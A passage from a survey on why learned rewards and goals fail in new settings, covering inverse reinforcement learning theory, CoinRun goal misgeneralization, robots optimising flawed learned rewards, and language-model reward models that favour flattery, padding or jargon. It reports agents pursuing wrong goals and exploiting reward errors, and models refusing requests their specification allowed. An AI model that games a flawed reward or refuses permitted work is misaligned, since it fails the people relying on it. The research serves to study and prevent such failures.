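Suppose one action takes the robot to the courtyard half the time in training. A shaped reward has to attach the courtyard bonus to the action itself, so it adds the average bonus, 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 points. When the robot leaves the courtyard it loses 10 points, or 9 after discounting. This happens half the time, so the average loss is also 4.5 points and the two cancel. If the same action always leads to the courtyard in deployment, the robot still gains 4.5 points but now loses 9, so the shaping makes the action look 4.5 points worse than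 it is.

A second environment can expose this, because shaping that cancels in one environment often doesn't cancel in another. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for when two environments are enough. The test assumes that the system knows each expert's full policy and the dynamics of both environments, and that the experts are entropy-regularised, meaning they trade some reward for variety in their actions.

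One expert leaves one unknown number per state, the state's potential, so two experts leave 2N unknowns for N states. Rolland and colleagues write the requirement that both policies fit the same reward as a set of linear equations. These equations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which never affects behaviour, exactly when the rank of their matrix (the number of independent equations) is 2N − 1. In their tests with random dynamics, 18 states and 100 random seeds, the rank was always the required 35.

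Most deployments don't need full knowledge of the reward. Rolland and colleagues also show that watching an expert in each of two environments is enough for a particular third one exactly when watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing further about the reward. Otherwise, some reward that fits both experts leads to suboptimal behaviour in the third environment. This resembles the test for preference queries in the previous section, where old answers settle a new choice only if that choice lies within the span of the old choices.

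The difference between the two tests matters when part of the environment changes by itself, as the weather does. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward then cannot be identified from any number of experts. But in their grid world with random wind, the reward learned from four experts, each facing a different mix of wind directions, was good enough for a new mix. They suspect that the number four is linked to the number of possible wind directions.

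Restricting the reward to a short list of features also makes it easier to identify. In a model of company investment with 400 states, two environments produced a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify an unrestricted reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the same two environments identified it exactly. However, if the designer left out a feature that mattered, the method would still give an exact answer, but for the wrong reward.

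Another way to get a guarantee is to add an assumption that selects one reward from the many that fit the expert's behavior. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing the average reward of a reference policy in every state. A designer could declare, for example, that standing still is always worth 0. The paper then proves limits on regret when a system learns from one environment and acts in another with different dynamics or a different discount factor. The guarantee applies to the selected reward, so it would be misleading if standing still were sometimes harmful, as when a robot blocks an ambulance bay.

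### When the expert is only nearly optimal

Real systems see a limited number of demonstrations, so they can only find a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank test can be badly misleading in that case.

The example has two states and two actions. The expert gets 1 point for each step in the good state and 0 in the bad state, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the first training environment, the next state is bad 75% of the time, whatever the expert does. In the second, it is bad 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises this probability by a small amount β. The two environments satisfy the rank test for any β above zero.

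The expert's actions make almost no difference in either environment, so the demonstrations give almost no evidence about which state the expert prefers. A system could learn the opposite of the true reward, a reward of −1 for each step in the good state. Under this reward, the expert would still be optimal in the first environment and, for small β, nearly optimal in the second.

Now suppose the system moves to an environment where an agent in the bad state can choose to leave, and an agent in the good state stays there forever. With the reversed reward, the agent mostly stays in the bad state. Its score is about 4.81 lower than the best available score of about 16.2. The 16.2 includes at most 10 points of reward, and the rest is a bonus for varied actions. Half the runs start in the good state, where the agent loses nothing. In the other half, it loses about 9.6 out of 15.5. (The figure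 of 4.81 fits this environment but not the formula printed in the paper, which seems to contain a misprint.)

The rank test gives only a yes or a no, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle that measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. They prove that the loss in any new environment is at most the expert's apparent error in training, multiplied by a constant and divided by the squared sine of half the angle. The bound is about 800 times larger at 2 degrees than at 60 degrees. In their grid-world experiments, the two experts faced wind from different directions. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the learned reward transferred better.

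The constant makes the bound hard to use. With the usual entropy bonus, it contains a factor that grows exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. For rewards of up to 1 point per step, a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of standard strength, that factor alone is e^20, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and say that when they can be improved is an open question. The bound can't certify a real robot, so it is best used as a guide to which pairs of environments are informative.

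Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to similar environments. Skalse and Abate's finding that even a slight change can be disastrous rests on different assumptions. They allow rewards of any size that depend on the state an action leads to. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the reward and make it depend only on the current state and action, so a huge reward can't amplify a slight change in the dynamics. A designer who can justify these limits has some grounds for confidence when the shift is small.

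Villin, Freihaut and colleagues proved the newest of these theorems in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). It applies to a system that chooses where to watch the expert. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. The worst loss across the available environments then falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments, but the bound on the warm-up phase grows with it.

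The same rate applies in environments outside the available set, but an extra error can remain there even with more demonstrations. For example, if none of the available environments reveals the expert's attitude to the wet concrete, choosing cleverly among them won't remove that error.

### Limiting the number of surprises

A system may not need to know the whole reward in advance if people can correct it as it works. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for the same person on a series of tasks. The person has a fixed background reward, such as courtesy to pedestrians, and each task adds a reward that the agent knows, such as points for parking. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best policy.

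The agent can learn the background reward very quickly if it designs the tasks itself. In every state, it offers the person a choice between staying and moving to a reference state worth 0, and it adds a known task reward for staying. If the person stays, the background reward and the task reward must add up to at least 0. The agent then adjusts the task reward and repeats the test, and each demonstration halves the range of possible background rewards in every state at once. If these rewards are known to lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed to determine them to within ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), however many states there are.

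This has limited practical use because the agent must be able to build any task it chooses, and each demonstration must show what the person would do in every state.

In the harder version, the agent has no control over the tasks, and an adversary may choose them. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a region of possible rewards in the shape of an ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere, and acts on the reward at its centre. Each surprise rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre. The algorithm then fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around what is left. With d features, the total number of surprises is at most:

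2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

With three features, weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 100 surprises. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, the limit also grows roughly as 1/ε².

No algorithm can avoid surprises altogether. An adversary can ask about one feature at a time and set each task so that the agent has about an even chance of being wrong. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of surprises then grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε). Ordinary tasks may cause far fewer surprises, because many of them resemble earlier ones.

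The upper limit holds for any sequence of tasks, including tasks in new environments, but it depends on the person noticing every serious mistake. Amin and colleagues say a loss nobody notices arguably shouldn't count as a mistake, which is hard to accept when the harm shows up later.

The limit also covers only the number of surprises, not when they happen or how much damage each one does. The delivery robot could make ten thousand trips over lawns and paths without surprising anyone and still make its first mistake about concrete later.

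## Where have learned rewards and goals failed in new settings?

To test whether real learning systems settle on the wrong reward or goal, researchers have mostly used video games and simulated robot tasks, where they know the true reward and can measure how much of it a system loses.

### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin always sat at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

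Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck would have a capability failure instead. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and found an example in an existing agent that nobody had designed to fail. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that followed the right order. When they paired it with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though its observations showed that it was losing points, and it did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

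An agent that ignores the coin in CoinRun still bumps into it quite often, so its success rate can look respectable. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with an agent that got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, but a simple script that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

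The agents in the original experiment had two neural networks, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's prediction was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin had no discernible effect on it. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned about the coin.

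The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, since the game gave points for reaching the coin wherever it was, but the policy went wrong. CoinRun therefore parallels the failure of a learned reward but is not an example of it. Both involve ambiguity. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same points on every training level, so the points did not distinguish between the two goals, just as the delivery robot's answers did not distinguish "lawn" from "green surface".

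When two goals fit the training equally well, the learner's built-in tendencies determine which one it follows. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designer cared about the shape and not the colour, and the agent could not have learned that from its training.

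### How much variation is enough?

The tie in CoinRun was easy to break. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agents became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent could then find coins anywhere in a level, although it had never seen one in the other 80% during training. Training apparently had to include enough levels where running to the end was a poor way to get the coin, but it didn't have to cover every position where the agent would later find one.

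Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the region where it could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the threshold in three similar grid worlds by varying the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, these levels had to make up about 1% of the total for the agent to learn the right goal when the wrong goal was a dish that usually held the cheese. The share had to be about 10% when the wrong goal was a corner of the maze or hoarding keys instead of opening chests.

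They also prove that including a few levels that distinguish the two goals may not help. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and only 1% of levels distinguish the goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 points of the best possible average, it may produce this agent.

The proposed remedy is to train more on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which tend to be the distinguishing ones. In the corner maze, when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, ordinary training failed but every version of this method tested succeeded. The method did less well in the game with keys and chests, where one version was worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The method also requires a reliable reward on the rare levels. A robot that gets its reward by asking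 people won't have a reliable one for those levels unless somebody has asked about them.

A single answer can help a lot if it resolves the ambiguity. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that analyzed images from the new CoinRun levels, without any reward information, and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. A person then only had to choose between two pictures. With the coin reward selected, the agent trained a little more and got the coin in 71.7% of the test levels.

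The same kind of failure occurs on physical robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations to take a book off a shelf by pulling it horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with a particular background colour, and white usually accompanied horizontal pulling. The test always used a white background, which misled the robot. It reached 84% success after a method called Cupid identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data. This is again a policy failure, because the robot copied motions and did not learn a reward.

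### When the comparisons never separate two features

The closest counterpart to CoinRun in preference learning is an experiment in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. Each comparison showed one trajectory that moved the large cube and one that moved the small cube, and the one that moved the large cube was always preferred. Within each task, the large cube was always the same colour in these comparisons, but the test swapped the cubes' colours.

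The table shows how often the learned reward gave the preferred trajectory the higher score. In one version the reward model received numerical measurements of the scene, and in the other it received camera images.

| Task | Measurements, same colours | Measurements, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
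| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

Guessing would get 50%, so a score of 5% means that the reward model had learned to judge almost entirely by colour. But the results vary a lot between tasks. With numerical measurements, the pushing reward worked almost as well after the swap, even though colour and size matched just as perfectly in its training data. Both rewards fit the comparisons, and training happened to find the right one.

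When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task in a version with two tasks, the standard methods improved only marginally. Attaching a reason to each answer, namely that the cube was larger, helped much more. When one reward model learned all four tasks from images, reasons raised its accuracy after the swap from between 53% and 87% to at least 96%. The reason in effect answers a question that was missing from the comparisons. However, a program wrote the reasons, and they were always true.

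*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) used a less extreme design, in which the two features nearly always match. In its grid worlds, the goal had its usual position or colour in 90% of training cases but could have any position or colour in the test. In one of these worlds, an agent had to cross a row of lava to reach the goal. It earned an average of 3.5 points when the system compared trajectories in the standard way, and 7.2 when the system chose informative trajectories and ranked them all in order. These averages combine runs in which the system learned the right goal with runs in which it learned the wrong one.

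Two established ways of choosing informative comparisons were often statistically indistinguishable from the standard method. This is surprising because in CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels were enough to help. A likely reason is that a game-playing agent sees an enormous number of levels, while a system that asks for comparisons can ask for only a limited number, and few of them may include exceptions. With only five runs per task, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

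A feature can also vary without it becoming clear how much the person cares about it. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Alice strongly prefers nonstop flights, and she also prefers cheap flights and dislikes flying at night. Both times, she booked the only nonstop flight available. Prices and departure times varied, but her dislike of stops decided both choices, so a reward that favours expensive night flights could fit them perfectly. The assistant learns that reward and books the worst flight on the next list.

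The assistant had too few answers, and the questions were too easy. This problem is unlike the delivery robot's ignorance about concrete, because the differences between Alice's options span all three features. Many answers with realistic mistakes would therefore eventually reveal her weights.

### Three robots that learned the wrong reward

More varied data might still prevent the failures that Tien and colleagues recorded in the reaching, feeding and scratching tasks. The 52,326 comparisons behind each reward came from only 324 trajectories, each paired with every other. The trajectories came from an expert robot that took random actions some fraction of the time, from never to always. Adding comparisons therefore added many new pairings but relatively little new behaviour.

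| Task | Success with 780 comparisons (40 trajectories) | With 7,140 (120 trajectories) | With 52,326 (324 trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Feeding a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% |

The feeding robot improved a great deal with more data, which fits the explanation that it had been trained on too few trajectories where the spoon went behind the patient's head.

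In the reaching robot's training data, high reward was weakly correlated with slightly faster joints, and the learned reward gave a small bonus for speed. When the robot optimised this reward, it spun its arm much faster than in any training trajectory, and the bonus became large. No comparison had involved such speeds. A single comparison between a fast spin and a successful reach might have corrected the reward, although one further experiment counts against this.

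In that experiment, Tien and colleagues added preference questions about the robot's latest behaviour. They took 10 new trajectories from the current robot, compared them with each other and with the old ones, updated the reward and the robot, and repeated this 50 times. The reward still predicted the preferences well, but the robot still performed poorly. If missing questions fully explained the poor performance, the added questions should have helped. However, the test was preliminary, and each round trained the reward and the robot only briefly.

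The scratching robot had a different problem. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, had moved far enough since its last contact, and did not press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved drastically when the experimenters added a single feature recording whether a scratch had occurred. The comparisons already varied in whether a scratch occurred, so better questions alone might not have helped.

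The missing-feature problem also appeared in another version of the feeding task, which left the food out of the reward model's input. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%.

In HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot, the learned reward did roughly agree with the true one when trained on 7,140 comparisons or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on the robot's forward speed. The reward model received this speed directly as an input.

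### A new learner in the same environment

A learned reward can fail even if the environment stays the same. In many systems, an agent trains on the learned reward while people compare its latest behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the reward at the end of this process and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They call it a relearning failure if the new agent does badly.

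In HalfCheetah, they varied the first agent's practice from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. As the first agent got more practice, it ran better, but the new agent ran worse. They hypothesize that a skilled first agent mostly produces good running, so the comparisons rarely show how to get from bad running to good. This would leave a new agent, which starts out running badly, with little useful guidance. In their simpler environments, more practice did not significantly increase failures.

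One of the simpler environments had two rooms joined by a small doorway, and an agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons barely covered the outer room. The neural network gave some places in the outer room very high scores for no good reason, and some of the new agents went to those places and earned almost no reward. Averaging the scores from five separately trained networks prevented this by making their arbitrary errors less extreme. All the new agents then did at least as well as the first ones.

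Of these experiments, the one with two rooms is closest to the delivery robot's situation. Most questions were about the inner room, and the reward for the outer room depended largely on the network. But a few questions did cover the outer room.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) also tested new learners in a changed environment. The task was to move a point around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. They learned rewards in one maze, then trained new agents on these rewards both in that maze and in a second one with the wall in a different position. An agent that kept its policy from the first maze would run straight into the wall in the second. The table gives the true reward the new agents earned, where numbers closer to zero are better.

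| Source of the reward | Original maze | Moved wall |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Comparisons | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, reward for states | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, reward for states and actions | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The reward learned from comparisons transferred well. It even beat the true reward in the second maze, probably because of chance differences in training. Moving a wall changes the best route but not the value of reaching the goal, and the comparisons presumably varied widely in how close the point came to the goal. The theory would therefore predict this success, which is the kind that advocates of learned rewards promise.

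The rewards learned from demonstrations also failed in the original maze, so moving the wall did not cause their failure. The agents that had trained alongside those rewards scored about −5 there. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the movements those agents made but not for the different movements of a new agent, which makes this another relearning failure.

The experiment also shows how easily a test can miss a difference between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues had developed a measure called EPIC, which gives the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 without training an agent. To test it, they wrote a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a remote spot behind the wall, which it scored above the goal. An agent trained on this reward scored −30.4. Yet the EPIC distance was 0.017 when the sample came from random movement and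 0.00005 when it came from an expert. The distance rose to about 0.4 only when the sample came from a mixture of the two, which got around the wall and then wandered.

### Simulated people and designed coincidences

Among the failures of rewards learned from comparisons, only the coloured cubes clearly involve an unconstrained dimension, because no training comparison separated size from colour. The moved goals, the spoon behind the head and the outer room are milder versions, in which some comparisons involved the deciding feature, but too few. The fast spin probably belongs with them, though it is unclear why new comparisons did not fix it. The scratching robot and the hidden food had other problems. No experiment exactly reproduces the wet concrete case, in which a feature absent from every comparison later decides the outcome.

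These preference experiments were also artificial, because computer programs stood in for people and derived their answers from a known true reward. This makes the failures easier to interpret, since they can't be the result of people changing their minds. But the programs answered only the questions they were given, whereas a patient who saw the spoon pass behind their head would probably say something, even if the system had only asked which of two motions was better.

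In several cases the researchers also chose the coincidence themselves, such as the colour of the cubes or the usual place of the goal. Their experiments prove that the failure can happen, but give little evidence of how often it would happen by accident. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their own examples. They propose taking features that stayed fixed in training, varying them in tests, and counting how many cause a failure. For rewards learned from real people's answers, a designer would learn much more from such a count than from another game in which the coin has been moved.

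## Do reward models for language models have the same gaps?

A reward model for text has no list of features to check, but the language model it usually starts from already distinguishes many qualities, such as politeness, humour and religious language. As with the delivery robot's questions, a choice between two replies gives information only about the ways the replies differ.

When features are listed in advance and the prior treats their weights as independent, answers about lawn don't change the weight on concrete. But in a network that learns its own features, many qualities share parameters, so training on one can change the score of another that never came up. For instance, if the network represents religious language and warmth in similar ways, comparisons that favour warm replies may also raise the score of religious ones.

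### Three comparisons about grief

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a person who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose a developer samples replies from a language model that rarely mentions faith, and collects these comparisons:

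| Preferred reply | Other reply |
|---|---|
| 150 words, practical advice, secular | 50 words, no advice, secular |
| 200 words, practical advice, secular | 100 words, no advice, secular |
| 250 words, practical advice, secular | 150 words, no advice, secular |

Many people answer each question, and 88% of them choose the reply on the left. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a lead of 2 points. The points for 100 extra words and the points for advice must therefore add up to 2, but the answers don't show how to divide them. The division matters when the system has to choose between a rambling 350-word reply with no advice and a 50-word reply with advice:

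| Points per 100 words | Points for advice | Score of the long reply | Score of the short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The developer could settle this with one more question, asking people to choose between a 50-word reply with advice and a 150-word reply without it. If 88% choose the short reply, only the top row fits. But no number of questions like these will show who wants a reply that mentions faith.

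The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this training as itself a distribution shift, because the chatbot may find lengths, formats and styles that were rare in the comparisons. The delivery robot comes across wet concrete only by chance, but training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring replies, and some of the highest scores may be errors on kinds of replies that the comparisons barely covered.

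### Good scores on one dataset, poor scores on the next

Weak-to-strong training simulates, on a small scale, people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A small model learns from a dataset's preference labels, then labels new comparisons, and a larger model learns only from the small model's labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models this way on one dataset and tested them on others nominally about the same thing, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

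The table shows how often Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of graded human preferences, agreed with the labels in three helpfulness datasets. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large student, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
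| Large model trained on the original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3, so a developer who tested it only on that dataset would be satisfied. But it did little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, a set of chat comparisons from the AI company Anthropic.

Le and colleagues suspect that training shifts the large model's internal representations towards features specific to the training dataset and away from more general features it had already learned. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a small penalty when the trained model's representation of a reply moves away from the copy's. It had the best or tied-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods.

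Some further evidence fits this explanation. When Le and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted a simple linear predictor to their representations, the predictor was 4.9 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring than without. But a stronger penalty, which kept the representations even closer to the original, made the reward model worse. And even with anchoring, a student from the Qwen family that learned from HelpSteer3 scored only 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

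The bottom row of the table suggests that weak labels are a small part of the problem. The large Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, whereas one trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scored 72.6%. Averaged over all the transfers, changing the dataset lowered the score by 5.2 points even with original labels. Weak labels lowered it by another 1.2 points with ordinary training and 0.2 with anchoring.

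Training on a different dataset can also help. A Llama model trained on the original labels of RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another harmlessness dataset, while a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%.

It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from unasked questions, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes. The preferred replies average 389 tokens (pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, so a model trained on HelpSteer3 learns from few comparisons between short replies.

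The people who label different datasets may also have different preferences. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and found that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, which the annotators of two other datasets disliked. The annotators of HH-RLHF, the collection that includes Anthropic Helpful, preferred replies that deflected unethical requests, while users of LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot replies, disliked refusals more than anything else. A reward model that learned one group's preferences perfectly would still be less accurate at predicting another's.

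### Borrowing from unlabelled replies

A developer may have plenty of replies from a new setting but no preference labels for them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method that uses these unlabelled replies. DIAL adds two small outputs to a language model. One learns to predict the preference labels in an existing dataset, and the other, called the critic, learns to distinguish that dataset's replies from those in the new setting. Training also adjusts the language model's representations to make the critic's task harder. If training succeeds, the model represents replies from the two settings similarly, and the learned scores should carry over.

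Wu and Choudhury tested four changes of setting. The first three rows give accuracy, and the last gives the correlation with human scores.

| Change of setting | Ordinary training | DIAL | Trained on labels from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal writing to noisy internet posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
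| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as training on new labels when only the language changed, but it closed little of the gap when the task changed from fragments to whole essays. This is probably because translation preserves most of what people care about, while a fragment can't show whether a whole essay is coherent.

In a toy task, the reward model had to pick the odd one out from five foods, four of which belonged to one category. If the four were always fruit in training, picking the food that wasn't a fruit worked as well as the intended rule. With ordinary training, the model learned such shortcuts and often did no better than guessing on other categories, but with DIAL it learned the intended rule.

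However, Wu and Choudhury describe a case where DIAL could fail. Suppose the labelled examples always contain four fruits and a vegetable, and the new ones always contain four vegetables and a fruit. The model could make the two sets look alike by matching fruit with vegetables, and still learn "not fruit". Unlabelled replies show which qualities vary in the new setting, but not whether people prefer more or less of them. DIAL can apply preferences learned from old comparisons to a new setting, but someone still has to ask people about any quality those comparisons never tested.

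### Finding out what the replies have in common

Movva and colleagues call a quality measurable if it varies between the two replies in a pair. To find these qualities in a dataset, they turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each difference using a few of 32 learned features, and a language model describes the features in words.

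This needs no preference labels, so a developer can check a planned set of comparisons before paying anyone to answer them. It produces a list of what varies, but the developer still has to notice what is missing. The list is also incomplete, since its features recovered only about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues looked for gaps along two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. They had language models generate replies to everyday prompts, selected replies that varied along these scales, and showed them to 15,000 people in five countries. Preferences differed widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies were almost all secular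 and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

Comparisons between such replies rarely include the alternative. When a model generated four replies independently, at least one of the four expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. These figures rose to 60% and 53% when Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a single model to write four replies together that represented diverse values, without naming any values. Standard training methods learned preferences for all four kinds of value much better from these replies than from replies sampled separately from 21 models. A language model judged which values each reply expressed. It was right 80% to 91% of the time on replies with known values, so its errors are too rare to explain differences this large.

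The new replies may have a gap in style. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM, whose replies came from 21 models separately, with Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built with the new method. PRISM's replies differ in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's replies differ more in content and values, but their style is relatively consistent, so they probably show less about which styles people prefer.

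### Length, lists and jargon

The trouble in the grief example comes from qualities that usually appear together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models credit the wrong one. A language model rewrote replies to add one quality at a time, such as extra words, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of replies.

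For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on more than half of the pairs. In the training data, when only one of the two replies contained jargon, people chose that reply only 54% of the time. Across all five qualities, the amount of the added quality correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with the people's.

A correlation in the training data isn't always misleading. When only one reply used a list, people in the training data chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models also favoured lists heavily, but the human judges mostly agreed with the models.

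Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs of responses that isolated each quality, always marking the exaggerated version as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same. This resembles adding the missing question about a short reply with advice. But the researchers decided for themselves which response should win, which is reasonable for padding but less so for lists.

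### What a written specification leaves open

Some developers also use a document in training, called a constitution or model specification, that describes how a model should behave. This document can leave a question open by omitting a case or by stating two principles without ranking them.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models' answers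 diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

Models from different companies may disagree because their developers wanted different things. A fairer test used five OpenAI models, which share a published specification. Three models judged the answers, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five tested. All five answers broke the specification, or arguably did, in 0.7% of the requests where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that at least one of several very different answers should satisfy a clear specification, so if they all fail, the specification probably has a fault.

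The judges also disagreed. A parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model wrote one. One judge accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, while another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The specification did not make clear whether an omission can break a rule about facts.

The closest parallel to an unasked preference question is a request where every answer complies with the specification. In one example, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the models refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges found every answer compliant, so the specification gave no reason to train models to give the more helpful answers.

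Comparing models' responses reveals a gap only if the models fill it differently. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues count this as a violation, because the specification requires models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Their judgment is debatable, since the specification also requires factual accuracy, but a search for disagreement alone would have missed the conflict. Many gaps may go unnoticed for the same reason if models lean towards the same values as consistently as the 21 in the earlier experiment did.

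### Does pretraining already supply the answers?

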